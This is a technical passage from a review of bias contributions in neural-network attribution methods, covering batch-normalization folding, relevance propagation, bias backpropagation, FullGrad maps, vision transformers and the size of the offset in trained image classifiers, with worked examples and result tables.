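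Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are likewise unaffected, because they average gradients of the same function. Pahde and colleagues also include guided backpropagation in this group, but its scores do not depend only on the function. It discards negative gradients at each ReLU, and exchanging the steps in DenseNet can change the sign of those gradients. For ReLU(2 − z) at z = 1, the gradient arriving at the ReLU is 1, so guided backpropagation keeps it and gives z a score of −1. In the folded form, 2 − min(z, 2), the gradient arriving at the activation function is −1. If the method applies its rule there, it discards this gradient and gives z a score of 0.

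Folding can change how the offset is divided. In the example, the offset of −1 consists of −1.5 from the running mean and 0.5 from β before folding, and is a single bias of −1 afterwards. The absolute values add up to 2 before folding and 1 after, so any method that takes absolute values before adding can give a different result for the same function.

A redundant bias before the normalization can make this difference arbitrarily large. If the neuron in the example had a bias of 100, the running mean would be 103 instead of 3. The parts would be 50, −51.5 and 0.5, whose magnitudes sum to 102, and folding would still give −1. Since training provides no useful gradient for this bias, its value may depend mostly on the network's initialization.

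When the normalization comes first, folding also moves its bias contribution into the next layer. In the network 4(h/2 − 1) + 1, the normalization layer contributes −4 and the next layer contributes 1. After folding, the normalization layer is gone and the next layer contributes −3. A chart of bias contributions by layer would change, even though the network computes the same function.

Folding can also increase the magnitudes. In the DenseNet example at z = 1, the off unit contributes nothing before folding, but afterwards it accounts for the 4 and the −4, whose magnitudes sum to 8. Starting the decomposition at the hidden layer has a similar effect, since the off unit's activity contribution rises from 0 to 4 while the later biases fall by 4.

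### Does folding change a FullGrad map?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper noted that batch normalization layers can be merged with adjacent layers and asked for a check that the explanation stays the same after merging. The main text of the published paper does not report this check, although its ImageNet experiment uses a VGG-16 with batch normalization.

Srinivas and Fleuret observe that the implicit biases from batch normalization are often much larger than the declared ones. When they discuss the properties of the decomposition, they assume a network without batch normalization "with no loss of generality". Folding justifies this assumption for the exact sum, but not for the FullGrad map, which takes the absolute value of each channel's bias contributions, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and then adds the channels.

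When batch normalization follows a convolution, the contributions of β and the running mean at each position are multiples of the same derivative. If the program treats them as two separate biases, their maps look identical once it has taken absolute values and rescaled, so the channel counts twice before folding and once after. If the program first combines them into the single constant c, folding leaves the map of a network like ResNet unchanged, because the convolutions have no biases to merge with c. In a network whose convolutions have biases, folding would still merge two maps into one.

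The public code gives some evidence of which constants it includes. According to the documentation of Idiap's *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps* (2019), the reference implementation from the authors' institute, a completeness check runs whenever a user initializes FullGrad. An example script reproduced by Snyk applies the method to a pretrained ResNet-18. The check can pass there only if the program includes both batch normalization constants, β and the part from the running means. Passing would not show whether the program keeps the two parts separate, because the check tests only their total.

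### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation is more sensitive to folding because its rules depend on each layer's weights. Some implementations bypass normalization layers and pass the relevance through unchanged. In the example with h = 3, the full output of 2 then reaches a neuron without a bias, which assigns all of it to h. After folding, the basic rule divides the 2 in proportion to the terms 3 and −1, so h gets 3 and the bias gets −1, which agrees with gradient times input. Treating the normalization as an affine layer with its own constant also gives h a score of 3, so the error comes from bypassing the layer, not from leaving it unfolded.

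Many practitioners use a rule that divides relevance only among the positive terms, and under this rule bypassing the normalization can assign relevance to the wrong input. Suppose a neuron computes 2h1 − h2 and the normalization multiplies it by −1. When h1 = 1 and h2 = 4, the result is −2 + 4 = 2, so h2 raises the output and h1 lowers it. Bypassing the normalization leaves 2h1 as the only positive term, so h1 gets all the relevance. Folding the normalization into the weights changes them to −2 and 1, so h2 gets all the relevance.

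Folding a normalization that follows a layer multiplies all of a neuron's terms by the same number, s, so it doesn't change the inputs' shares if s is positive and the rule ignores biases. When the normalization comes before the layer, each input has its own scale, so the shares can change even without biases.

Guillemot and colleagues compared folding with bypassing on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For MNIST they trained three fully connected networks: one without batch normalization, one with it before the fully connected layers and one with it after them. They also trained two networks with four convolutional layers, one with batch normalization and one without. These five networks classified between 97.4% and 99.2% of the test images correctly. The CIFAR-10 network had seven convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalization, and reached 93.8% accuracy.

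Guillemot and colleagues judged the heat maps by eye, expecting strong colour on the object's contours and little on the background. By this standard, folding improved the maps of the convolutional networks. The maps of the fully connected networks with batch normalization highlighted the whole centre of the image and were unusable whether the layers were folded or bypassed. Guillemot and colleagues suggest that this may happen because MNIST digits always appear in the same place, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the fully connected network without batch normalization produced good maps for the same digits. Judging by eye also favours maps that match what a person would look at, which need not be what the network uses.

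Pahde and colleagues used numerical scores to measure the effect of folding on heat maps from four pretrained classifiers. They computed the maps before and after folding for up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using three methods. Excitation backprop divides relevance among positive terms only. LRP-α2β1 doubles the relevance given to positive terms and subtracts the share of the negative terms. LRP-ε+ uses the positive-terms rule in convolutional layers and nearly the basic rule in fully connected ones.

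In the table, faithfulness is the average drop in the class score as the experimenters blur the image region by region, starting with the most relevant. Localization is the fraction of total relevance that lies inside a box around the object. Higher is better for both, and each cell gives the values before and after folding.

| Network | Measure | Excitation backprop | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-ε+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
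| VGG-16 | Faithfulness | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | Localization | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | Faithfulness | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| ResNet-18 | Localization | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Faithfulness | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Localization | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
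| DenseNet-121 | Faithfulness | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | Localization | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

DenseNet gained most. Its maps also became much more stable under small changes to the image, with the average sensitivity of LRP-ε+ falling from 0.63 to 0.19. For ResNet-18, localization improved with all three methods while faithfulness stayed the same to two decimal places. More relevance inside the box is therefore weak evidence that a map describes the network better, especially since ImageNet objects tend to be in the centre of the image, as Pahde and colleagues point out.

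On EfficientNet, however, folding lowered both scores for LRP-α2β1. Faithfulness also fell on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, from 0.18 to 0.11. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this rule suits EfficientNet poorly. They name this combination as the only exception to the improvement in localization, but their results show a similar loss for excitation backprop on ImageNet. On Pascal VOC, excitation backprop improved from 0.26 to 0.37.

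Results were also mixed for the network that answers questions about images. For complex questions, Pahde and colleagues measured the fraction of the most relevant pixels that lay on the objects needed for the answer. Folding raised this fraction from 0.54 to 0.63 for relevance propagation and lowered it from 0.66 to 0.62 for excitation backprop.

These comparisons keep the propagation rule fixed, but the best rule may depend on whether the network is folded. Pahde and colleagues also varied how strongly the rule favours positive terms in four groups of layers of a VGG-13. They tried six settings per group, for a total of 1,296 combinations, each with and without folding. For the early convolutional layers, the setting with the best faithfulness depended heavily on whether they had folded the network. A rule chosen for one form of a network can therefore work less well for the other, even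 though both compute the same function.

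## Turning bias contributions into scores for input features

A bias contribution belongs to a neuron, but most people who ask for an explanation want to know which parts of the input, such as pixels, words or letters of DNA, led to the output. Researchers have converted bias contributions into input scores in two main ways. Bias backpropagation divides the offset among the features and keeps the total exact. The FullGrad map turns the bias contributions of convolutional layers into images and adds them up, but the total is no longer exact.

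### Why the offset does not determine its own division

The small network

2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 3) + 0.5

outputs 0.5 at (2, 1), where the gradient-times-input scores are 2 and 3 and the offset is −4.5. For two input scores to sum to the output, x1 and x2 must absorb the −4.5 between them, and any two numbers with that sum will do. Equal shares give final scores of −0.25 and 0.75. Shares in proportion to the original scores give 0.2 and 0.3. Charging everything to x1 gives −2.5 and 3. All three pairs sum to 0.5, but they disagree about whether x1 raised or lowered the output.

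Dividing the bias contribution in proportion to the scores multiplies every score by the same factor, here 0.1. The heat map keeps its pattern, so the biases add no information to it. At (−1, 1) the scores are 1 and 1 and the output is −0.5, so the factor is −0.25 and both scores change sign. If the scores sum to zero and the output is not zero, no factor can make them sum to the output.

*VisualBackProp* (2016) applies a similar idea neuron by neuron. It defines the contributions of pixels through an equivalent network that has no biases and whose weights are rescaled to compensate. In the small network at (2, 1), the first neuron's terms sum to 3 without the bias and its output is 2, so its weights must be multiplied by 2/3. The second neuron's terms sum to 1 and its output is 4, so its weights must be multiplied by 4. The scores of x1 and x2 become −16/3 and 16/3, far from the original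 2 and 3. Rescaling can't absorb the output bias of 0.5 here, because the two terms of the output layer, 4 and −4, sum to zero and would still do so after multiplication by any common factor.

Completeness alone therefore doesn't determine how to divide the bias contributions among the input features. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution method rests on assumptions of this kind. One of the five they list is the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a method passes back through the network.

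### Bias backpropagation

The method of Wang and colleagues works from the output back to the input. It starts by placing the output bias at the output neuron, then repeats two steps for each layer:

1. Divide the amount A_p at each neuron p among the neurons or features q that feed it, in shares α_pq that sum to 1.
2. At each neuron q, add up the amounts that arrive and the neuron's own bias contribution c_q.

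In symbols,

A_q = c_q + Σ_p α_pq A_p

Input features have no biases, so c_q is zero for them, and the amounts that reach them are their shares of the offset.

The shares sum to the offset, which is the sum of all bias contributions, because the first step moves amounts without changing their total and the second adds each layer's bias contributions exactly once. The term c_q in the printed pseudocode is worth checking. For a single logit, the printed expression equals the bias contribution of a whole layer, so adding it at every neuron would count that contribution many times.

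This argument holds for any shares that sum to 1, so Wang and colleagues had to choose the shares on other grounds. They propose three rules. One of them treats a bias as compensation for the other terms in the weighted sum:

α_pq = exp(s_pq/T) / Σ_r exp(s_pr/T), where s_pq = −sign(b_p) · w_pq h_q

Here w_pq h_q is the term that input q adds to neuron p's weighted sum, b_p is the bias of p, and T is a temperature that Wang and colleagues set to 1. The sum covers only inputs with nonzero terms. If the bias is negative, the largest positive term gets the largest share. The reasoning is that the positive terms were too large and the bias had to correct them. If the bias is positive, the most negative term gets the largest share. The other two rules base the shares on how much each input contributes through the gradient term.

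In the small network at (2, 1), the output bias is positive, at 0.5, and the hidden neurons add 4 and −4 to the output. The compensation rule therefore assigns nearly all of the output bias to the second neuron. Adding the neurons' own bias contributions of −2 and −3 gives totals of about −2 and −2.5.

The first neuron has a negative bias, and x1 and x2 add 2 and 1 to its weighted sum. Their shares of its bias contribution are 0.73 and 0.27, so they get −1.46 and −0.54. The second neuron has a positive bias, and x1 and x2 add 2 and −1 to its weighted sum. Their shares are 0.05 and 0.95, so they get −0.12 and −2.38. In total, x1 gets −1.58 and x2 gets −2.92, which sum to −4.5. Adding these to the gradient-times-input scores gives 0.42 for x1 and 0.08 for x2.

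The result depends heavily on the temperature:

| Temperature | Shares of the offset for x1 and x2 | Final scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −2 and −2.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.58 and −2.92 | 0.42 and 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Very large | −2.25 and −2.25 | −0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 |

Depending on T, x1's score can be most of the output, zero, or negative, and the network provides no basis for choosing T. The scores also depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the first neuron's weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the neuron's terms become 20 and 10, and x1's share of that neuron's amount rises from 0.73 to almost 1.

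The rule also cannot always distribute the whole offset. At (−3, 1) both hidden neurons are off, so every term of the output layer is zero and the rule cannot assign the output bias of 0.5 to any input. The shares sum to the offset only if every neuron with an amount to pass on has at least one nonzero input. A pixel with value zero never gets a share, just as its gradient-times-input score is always zero.

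The reasoning behind the rule is also open to doubt. Wang and colleagues describe large positive terms as "the causal factor leading to the negative bias term". At inference, the bias is −1 whatever the input, so a large x1 in one example did not cause it. Training may well have made the bias negative because the neuron's inputs tend to be large.

### What the bias maps add to gradient maps

Wang and colleagues drew the shares as heat maps for photographs from ImageNet and from STL-10, a smaller image dataset. They took the 10% of pixels with the strongest response in each bias map and calculated what percentage were missing from the gradient map. For the three rules, this was 59.4%, 56.3% and 55.2% on ImageNet and 50.5%, 48.3% and 43.9% on STL-10. In a picture of a fireguard, the bias map highlighted both the fire and the guard, while the gradient map showed only the guard.

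They conclude that the two kinds of map are complementary. The percentages only weakly support this, because a map of random noise would differ from the gradient map even more. If the gradient map's pixels are also its top 10%, they would exclude about 90% of the top pixels in an unrelated map. On ImageNet, the bias maps therefore overlap with the gradient maps about four times as much as expected by chance, and the pixels that differ could be useful or irrelevant.

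Wang and colleagues also set the biases in the first two, four or six layers of VGG-11 to zero before computing the shares. Maps that used the biases of all layers showed the most complete outlines of objects. Without the early biases, the compensation rule's maps mainly highlighted parts such as the head of a dog or a bird, and the other two rules' maps mainly highlighted contours. Under the compensation rule, zeroing the early biases removes their contributions and also changes how the contributions of later biases reach the pixels. This is because a neuron with a bias of zero has s_pq = 0 for every input, so it passes on whatever arrives from above in equal shares.

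The digit-flip test, which Shrikumar and colleagues designed for DeepLIFT, gives better evidence because it measures the network's response. The experimenter scores the pixels of a handwritten digit for two classes, such as 8 and 3, and erases those that favour the original class over the target class. The result is the change in log-odds, or how far the difference between the two logits moves towards the target. Bias backpropagation performed about as well as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The shares of the offset therefore carry information about the class, though this doesn't show that any one way of dividing the offset is right.

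### The FullGrad map

Srinivas and Fleuret do not divide the offset among the pixels. They use the fact that the bias contributions of a convolutional channel already form an image, with one value per position, and compute

FullGrad map = ψ(g ⊙ x) + Σ ψ(bias contributions of one channel)

where the sum covers every channel of every convolutional layer and g ⊙ x is the image of gradient-times-input scores. The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales them so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, and enlarges the result to the size of the input by bilinear interpolation.

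In the example of the filter that adds two neighbouring pixels and subtracts 2, applied to the row (1, 0, 3, 2), the output was 9, the pixels' scores were 0, 0, 15 and 4, and the bias contributions at the three positions were 0, −6 and −4. After ψ, the scores become 0, 0, 1 and 0.27. The bias contributions become 0, 1 and 0.67, which interpolation stretches to 0, 0.67, 0.89 and 0.67. Adding these to the scores gives the FullGrad map, 0, 0.67, 1.89 and 0.93. Its values sum to about 3.5 instead of 9, and the second pixel now has a score of 0.67 although its value is zero.

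Four steps break the exact total:

- Taking absolute values discards the signs, so a bias that lowers the output brightens the map as much as one that raises it.
- Rescaling gives every channel the same range, so a channel whose contributions reach 0.001 counts as much as one whose contributions reach 10.
- Enlarging a 14-by-14 map to 224 by 224 gives it 256 times as many values and increases its sum by about the same factor.
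- The map leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

Srinivas and Fleuret call the map approximate for these reasons. They also say that omitting ψ and summing over positions recovers the exact output. In a network with fully connected layers, the sum is exact only if it also includes the biases of those layers.

The FullGrad map omits the biases of fully connected layers, which weakens two of the FullGrad paper's arguments. The paper criticizes gradient maps because randomizing a network's output bias doesn't change them, but it doesn't change the FullGrad map either if the classifier ends in a fully connected layer. The paper also points out that for the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the exact decomposition assigns the whole output to the output bias. In a classifier, the map would usually omit this contribution, because the output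 bias usually belongs to a fully connected layer.

Srinivas and Fleuret defend the rescaling because it lets each channel "vote independently" on the importance of a location, and they found that it gave the sharpest maps. In VGG-16, however, the convolutional layers have 4,224 channels, so the gradient-times-input map is only one of 4,225 terms. Grabska-Barwińska points out that layers with smaller maps usually have more channels, so FullGrad gives too much weight to low-resolution maps. In VGG-16, 1,536 channels have 14-by-14 maps, and only 128 have full-resolution maps.

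A NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper noted that a neuron in a deep layer responds to a large part of the image, but the map places its bias contribution only around the corresponding position. The reviewer also showed that keeping the signs of the contributions can mislead, using the function y = 10 − ReLU(b − x). With b = 5 and x = 2, the output is 7, the score of x is 2 and b contributes −5. Adding b's contribution to the score of x gives −3, which suggests that x lowers the output, although increasing x raises it. Taking the absolute value avoids this mistake but also hides the sign of contributions that really are negative.

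Later papers do not always use the name FullGrad for the same computation. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) uses FullGrad to show where a classifier lacks evidence or has conflicting evidence. It describes the method as averaging the gradients of each channel in the last convolutional layer and weighting the channel's activations by that average. This is Grad-CAM, an older method that doesn't use bias contributions, but the paper then says that FullGrad also includes bias gradients from the entire network.

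### How FullGrad performed in its first tests

Srinivas and Fleuret first tested the map on the ImageNet validation images, using VGG-16 with batch normalization. They blackened the pixels with the lowest scores and measured the fractional change in the logit of the most confident class. A good map should give its lowest scores to pixels that have little effect on the output, so a smaller change is better. Blackening the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest caused less change than blackening those scored lowest by Grad-CAM, plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

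Srinivas and Fleuret removed the least important pixels because removing the most important ones had not distinguished the methods well. Blackened pixels create sharp edges that disrupt the network's output wherever they are, so several methods did about as well as removing pixels at random. One reviewer asked why removing unimportant pixels would not create the same edges. Srinivas and Fleuret claim only that their test partly separates the effect of the edges from the effect of losing information.

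Their other main test was remove-and-retrain on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from every image, retrained a nine-layer VGG network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If the highest-scoring pixels were the important ones, accuracy should fall sharply. Averaged over three runs, it fell most with FullGrad. But the scores explain the original network, not the retrained one. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels.

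The reviewer who objected to the loss of signs also asked for the digit-flip test, which the published paper includes. Srinivas and Fleuret turned images of an 8 into a 3 and repeated the pixel-removal test on MNIST. Both tests used FullGrad without rescaling, once with absolute values and once without. In the table, higher is better for the digit flip and lower is better for pixel removal, shown for a removal fraction of 0.7. The numbers after ± are the reported spreads.

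| Method | Digit flip: change in log-odds | Pixel removal: fractional change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 ± 8.21 | 0.98 ± 0.34 |
| Gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 | 0.52 ± 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 | 0.004 ± 0.06 |
| FullGrad with absolute values | 8.26 ± 21.44 | 0.08 ± 0.11 |
| FullGrad without absolute values | 12.93 ± 18.20 | 0.34 ± 0.23 |

Dropping the absolute value improved FullGrad on the digit flip and made it worse on pixel removal. This makes sense because flipping a digit requires knowing which pixels count for and against each class, while finding dispensable pixels requires only the magnitudes of their scores. On the digit flip, FullGrad without the absolute value beat the plain gradient by only about 1, with spreads of about 18. Integrated gradients did best on pixel removal, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that MNIST may suit that method because its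 pixels are either black or white and removed pixels are black.

Keeping the signs and dropping the rescaling lowered FullGrad's results on the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 tests. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise users to choose the post-processing according to the evaluation that matters for their application. Because the published map's success on ImageNet is partly due to its post-processing, that success alone can't show that the bias contributions make the map work.

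### Bias maps against activity maps

To test the bias contributions directly, Grabska-Barwińska made two maps for every layer of VGG-16, one from the bias contributions and one from the neurons' activity contributions (output times derivative). She used absolute values and bilinear enlargement for both, so the maps differed only in which contributions they showed.

She removed pixels in order, starting with the least important, until the network changed its classification, and recorded how much of the image's signal she had removed by then. She then repeated the removal with a map that the same method had produced for a different image, and subtracted this second result from the first. This control matters because following a smooth map removes large connected areas and creates fewer edges. Maps that combine several layers are smoother, and she could remove more signal with them than with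 single-layer maps, even when the maps came from the wrong image. Srinivas and Fleuret compared their maps only with random pixels, so part of FullGrad's advantage on ImageNet could come from smoothness.

The activity maps were more accurate than the bias maps in every layer, with p-values ranging from below 10⁻⁵ in the third layer to below 10⁻¹³⁰ in the last. When she used linear instead of bilinear enlargement, the difference remained highly significant in all layers except the eleventh. The result fits the fact that an activity contribution reflects everything a neuron passes on, while a bias contribution reflects only its constant.

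Grabska-Barwińska then added maps from several layers, as FullGrad does. The activity maps of the top three layers alone beat her version of FullGrad on VGG-16, and including all the hidden layers improved the result further. Adding the gradient-times-input map of the pixels made it worse. Her version of FullGrad sums the bias contributions of a layer's channels before taking absolute values and rescaling, so positive and negative contributions from different channels can cancel, which they can't do in the published version. The single-layer comparison of activity maps with bias maps doesn't depend on her version of FullGrad, but it also sums over channels first.

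Adding activity contributions from several layers gives a total even further from the output. In the two-layer network 4 ReLU(3 ReLU(x + 2) − 5) + 1 at x = 1, the input and the two hidden neurons have contributions of 12, 36 and 16. These sum to 64, while the output is 17, because the sum counts much of the same output again at each layer. If such a sum gives better maps than FullGrad, the exact decomposition behind FullGrad can't be the main reason for its success. Grabska-Barwińska attributes that success to combining layers. She also found that removing the biases from ResNet-50 did not improve its best maps, even though the scores then summed exactly to the output.

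Combining layers does not always help, however. In ResNet-50 the best result came from the top two layers, and adding more made it slightly worse. She suspects that the network creates artefacts in the lower layers because it shrinks its maps by skipping positions without pooling them first.

### FullGrad in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines them by attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the patches. It also uses layer normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of the current input instead of a stored one. Neither operation is affine, even at inference and within a small region of input space.

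*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows how multiplication and division affect the sum of input and bias contributions. If the contributions sum to the output for each of two functions, they sum to twice the output for the functions' product and to zero for their quotient. Both results follow from Euler's identity for homogeneous functions, with the biases treated as inputs. Doubling the inputs and biases together quadruples the product of two functions that are homogeneous of degree one, but leaves their quotient unchanged. Layer normalization behaves almost like a quotient, so the sum of the contributions nearly vanishes when they are propagated back through it.

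On 100 ImageNet images and seven models, the sum of FullGrad's terms differed from the output by 11.0 on average, compared with 8.3 for gradient-times-input, so adding the bias contributions made the total less accurate. These sums left out implicit biases, which would close the gap by definition. Some work on transformers still uses the ReLU formula. *TriggerNet* (2025), a system for detecting mites on plants, applies FullGrad to a vision transformer by adding the input and bias contributions, but that total generally does not equal the output.

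Mehri and colleagues correct the sum by changing the backward pass. They treat the attention weights and standard deviations as constants, and where the network multiplies two branches, they halve the gradient of each. With curved activation functions, they also hold the gate factor constant, which replaces the slope σ′(z) with the ratio σ(z)/z, as Armenta does. The average error then falls to 0.0. However, the corrected derivatives are no longer the gradient of the network, so they don't give the effect of a small change in the input.

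They apply this correction to several methods, including FullGrad+, which combines the two kinds of map that Grabska-Barwińska compared by adding the activity contributions of every layer to all the bias contributions. The table gives averages over the seven models. The deletion score is higher when removing the highest-scoring parts of an image damages the classification more, and the segmentation score is higher when the map matches the object's outline better.

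| Method | Deletion, before → after correction | Segmentation, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Gradient-times-input | 30.7 → 45.1 | 39.9 → 54.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 → 64.2 | 43.4 → 67.9 |

For one of the models, EVA2-S, nearly all of the gain of corrected FullGrad+ over corrected gradient-times-input came from the activity contributions of the other layers, and very little came from the biases. Corrected gradient-times-input had a deletion score of 64.1, while corrected FullGrad+ scored 71.5 without bias contributions and 71.7 with them. The segmentation scores, in the same order, were 72.1, 79.2 and 79.4.

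An exact sum is not a reliable guide to the quality of these maps either. Leaving out the bias contributions breaks the sum but hardly affects their quality. Mehri and colleagues conclude that the biases are necessary for completeness in theory, but that implementations can omit them without serious consequences. The deletion score fell to 49.9 when layer normalization was left uncorrected, but rose back to 61.2 when attention was left uncorrected as well.

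## How large the constant is in trained networks

Researchers have used three measures of how much the offset matters in networks trained for real tasks. The first divides the offset by the output. The second keeps the gates fixed at their values for each input, drops either g·x or the offset, and counts how many predictions are still correct. The third sets every bias to zero, reruns the network so that the gates can change, and measures its accuracy.

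These measurements can disagree even for a single input. Suppose the output of the small network

2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 3) + 0.5

is the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, so the network predicts A when the output is positive and B when it is negative:

| Input | Output | Offset divided by output | Linear part g·x alone | Offset alone | Output with biases at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
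| (2, 1) | 0.5 (A) | −9 | 5 (A) | −4.5 (B) | 5 (A) |
| (0.4, 0.2) | −2.7 (B) | 0.93 | −0.2 (B) | −2.5 (B) | 1 (A) |
| (−0.5, 1) | −1 (B) | 2.5 | 1.5 (A) | −2.5 (B) | 1 (A) |

At (2, 1), the offset is nine times as large as the output, but the network still predicts A when the offset is removed. At (0.4, 0.2), removing the offset leaves the prediction at B, but setting the biases to zero changes it to A because the first neuron switches on. At (−0.5, 1), either change reverses the prediction.

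All three measurements also depend on how the inputs are preprocessed, because shifting the inputs and adjusting the biases to compensate changes the offset but not the output. A published percentage therefore applies to one network with one preprocessing method.

### The offset as a share of the class score

Chen and colleagues measured the ratio on 300 random images from the Pascal VOC 2012 validation set, averaging over its 20 classes. They used VGG-19 with and without batch normalization, and ResNet-101, which also has batch normalization. For each network they started the decomposition at different layers.

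In the first convolutional layers, the offset was about 60% to 100% of the class score. If these are signed averages, the gradient-times-input scores accounted for the remaining 0% to 40%. The ratio of offset to class score was much higher in the two networks with batch normalization than in plain VGG-19. It fell steadily from layer to layer in plain VGG-19 and more abruptly towards the final layers in the other two networks.

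The ratio has to fall eventually, because a decomposition that starts at a later layer includes fewer biases. It may not fall steadily, since bias contributions can cancel. For example, the two-layer network 4 ReLU(3 ReLU(x + 2) − 5) + 1 outputs 17 at x = 1. The offset is 5 when the decomposition starts at the input, −19 when it starts at the first hidden neuron, and 1 when it starts at the second.

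The ratio can also exceed 1. Grabska-Barwińska found that ResNet-50 gave the correct class a score of 18.3 for a photograph of a gazelle, but that at many layers the activity contributions summed to a negative number. The biases after each of those layers must therefore contribute more than 18.3 in total.

### The gap between the two leading classes

A classifier picks the class with the largest logit, so a constant that raises all logits equally doesn't affect its decision. Suppose the two leading classes have logits of 12 and 10, which include constants of 9 and 8.8. The constants make up 75% and 88% of the logits, but only 10% of the gap between them (0.2 out of 2).

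Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, measured this share of the gap on the CIFAR-10 test images. They compared small residual networks (ResNet-20) that differed in their normalization layers:

| Normalization | What each mean and variance cover | Role of the biases in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | One channel, across all images in the batch | Most of the gap in some models |
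| Instance | One channel of one image | Most of the gap in some models |
| Layer | All channels and positions of one image | Not decisive |
| Position | All channels at one position of one image | Tended to favour the runner-up |

Only batch normalization uses stored means at inference. The other three compute the mean from the current image, so subtracting it is a linear operation on the input and adds no constant. With instance normalization, the large share must therefore come from trained constants such as β.

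These results do not transfer directly to ReLU networks. Böhle and colleagues study B-cos networks, which shrink a neuron's weighted sum when its input and weights point in different directions. The output of such a network still equals an input-dependent matrix times the input, plus a constant, but the matrix is not the gradient.

### Does a large offset make a network robust?

Within a region, robustness to small changes in the input requires a small gradient. Chen and colleagues interpret their large ratios as a sign of this robustness, but a ratio near 1 only means that g·x is small compared with the output. This can happen even with a large gradient if large positive and negative terms in g·x cancel.

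For example, suppose the sign of f(x1, x2) = 100x1 − 100x2 + 1 determines the class. At (1, 1) the linear part is zero and the offset is the whole output, so the ratio is 1. Raising x2 by 0.02 changes the output from 1 to −1. The function 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 has the same output at (1, 1) and no offset, but its nearest input with a different class is 200 times as far away.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, give the exact distance for a piecewise affine classifier. For the predicted class i, the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction is the smallest value, over all other classes j, of

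(f_i − f_j) / ‖g_i − g_j‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula holds if the region extends that far. The offsets enter only through the gap in the numerator, so with the gradients fixed, an offset that favours the predicted class does increase the distance. But the size of the offset says nothing about the denominator.

Regions around real images are usually too small for the formula to be exact, but Etmann and colleagues found that on ImageNet it gave a fairly realistic estimate of the distances found by adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an image that alter the prediction. They also fine-tuned ResNet-50 with penalties of different strengths on the loss gradient. The more robust networks had a larger median |g·x|/‖g‖, which measures how closely the image and the gradient align. The larger median does not determine the offset's share, because a shorter gradient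 can also increase |o|/‖g‖.

Chen and colleagues support their interpretation by claiming that networks with batch normalization, which had the larger ratios, resist adversarial attacks better. Two other studies contradict this claim. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) found on five standard datasets that batch normalization reduced robustness to small adversarial changes and to noise by double-digit percentages.

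Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute the vulnerability to the stored means and variances. Adversarial images shift the values that reach the normalization layers, so the stored statistics no longer fit them. When the researchers computed the statistics from the current batch instead, the vulnerability disappeared. The stored means contribute to the offset, so some of the constants that Chen and colleagues associate with robustness may be part of the mechanism that weakens it.

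### Dropping one part while the gates stay fixed

Wang and colleagues tested how well each part of the local affine map classifies images. They let each test image set the gates of a trained network, then picked the class with the largest logit using the whole map, the linear part alone or the offset alone. Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing. The figures are test accuracies in percent:

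| Dataset | Random guessing | Whole network | Linear part alone | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 |

The constant in a ReLU network can classify images, unlike the constants in a linear classifier, which always favour the same class. It carries information about the image because the image sets the gates that determine which biases contribute. Its accuracy of 62.2% on CIFAR-10 means that the pattern of active neurons, read through the biases alone, is often enough to identify the class.

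Removing the offset lowers accuracy by 19.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 26.5 on CIFAR-100 and 18.6 on Fashion-MNIST. The drop on Fashion-MNIST is almost as large as on CIFAR-10, although the offset alone is far less accurate there, so an offset that classifies poorly by itself can still correct many of the linear part's mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe cases in which the linear part gives the correct class a negligible or negative logit, and only a large offset raises it above the others.

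On CIFAR-10 the two parts alone reach accuracies of 71.5% and 62.2%. These sum to more than 100% because both parts classify many of the same images correctly, so they are not shares of the network's performance. In an earlier draft, Wang and colleagues wrote that the offset alone achieves 30–40% of the full network's performance. By the table's figures, it achieves 68% of that performance on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100 and 26% on Fashion-MNIST.

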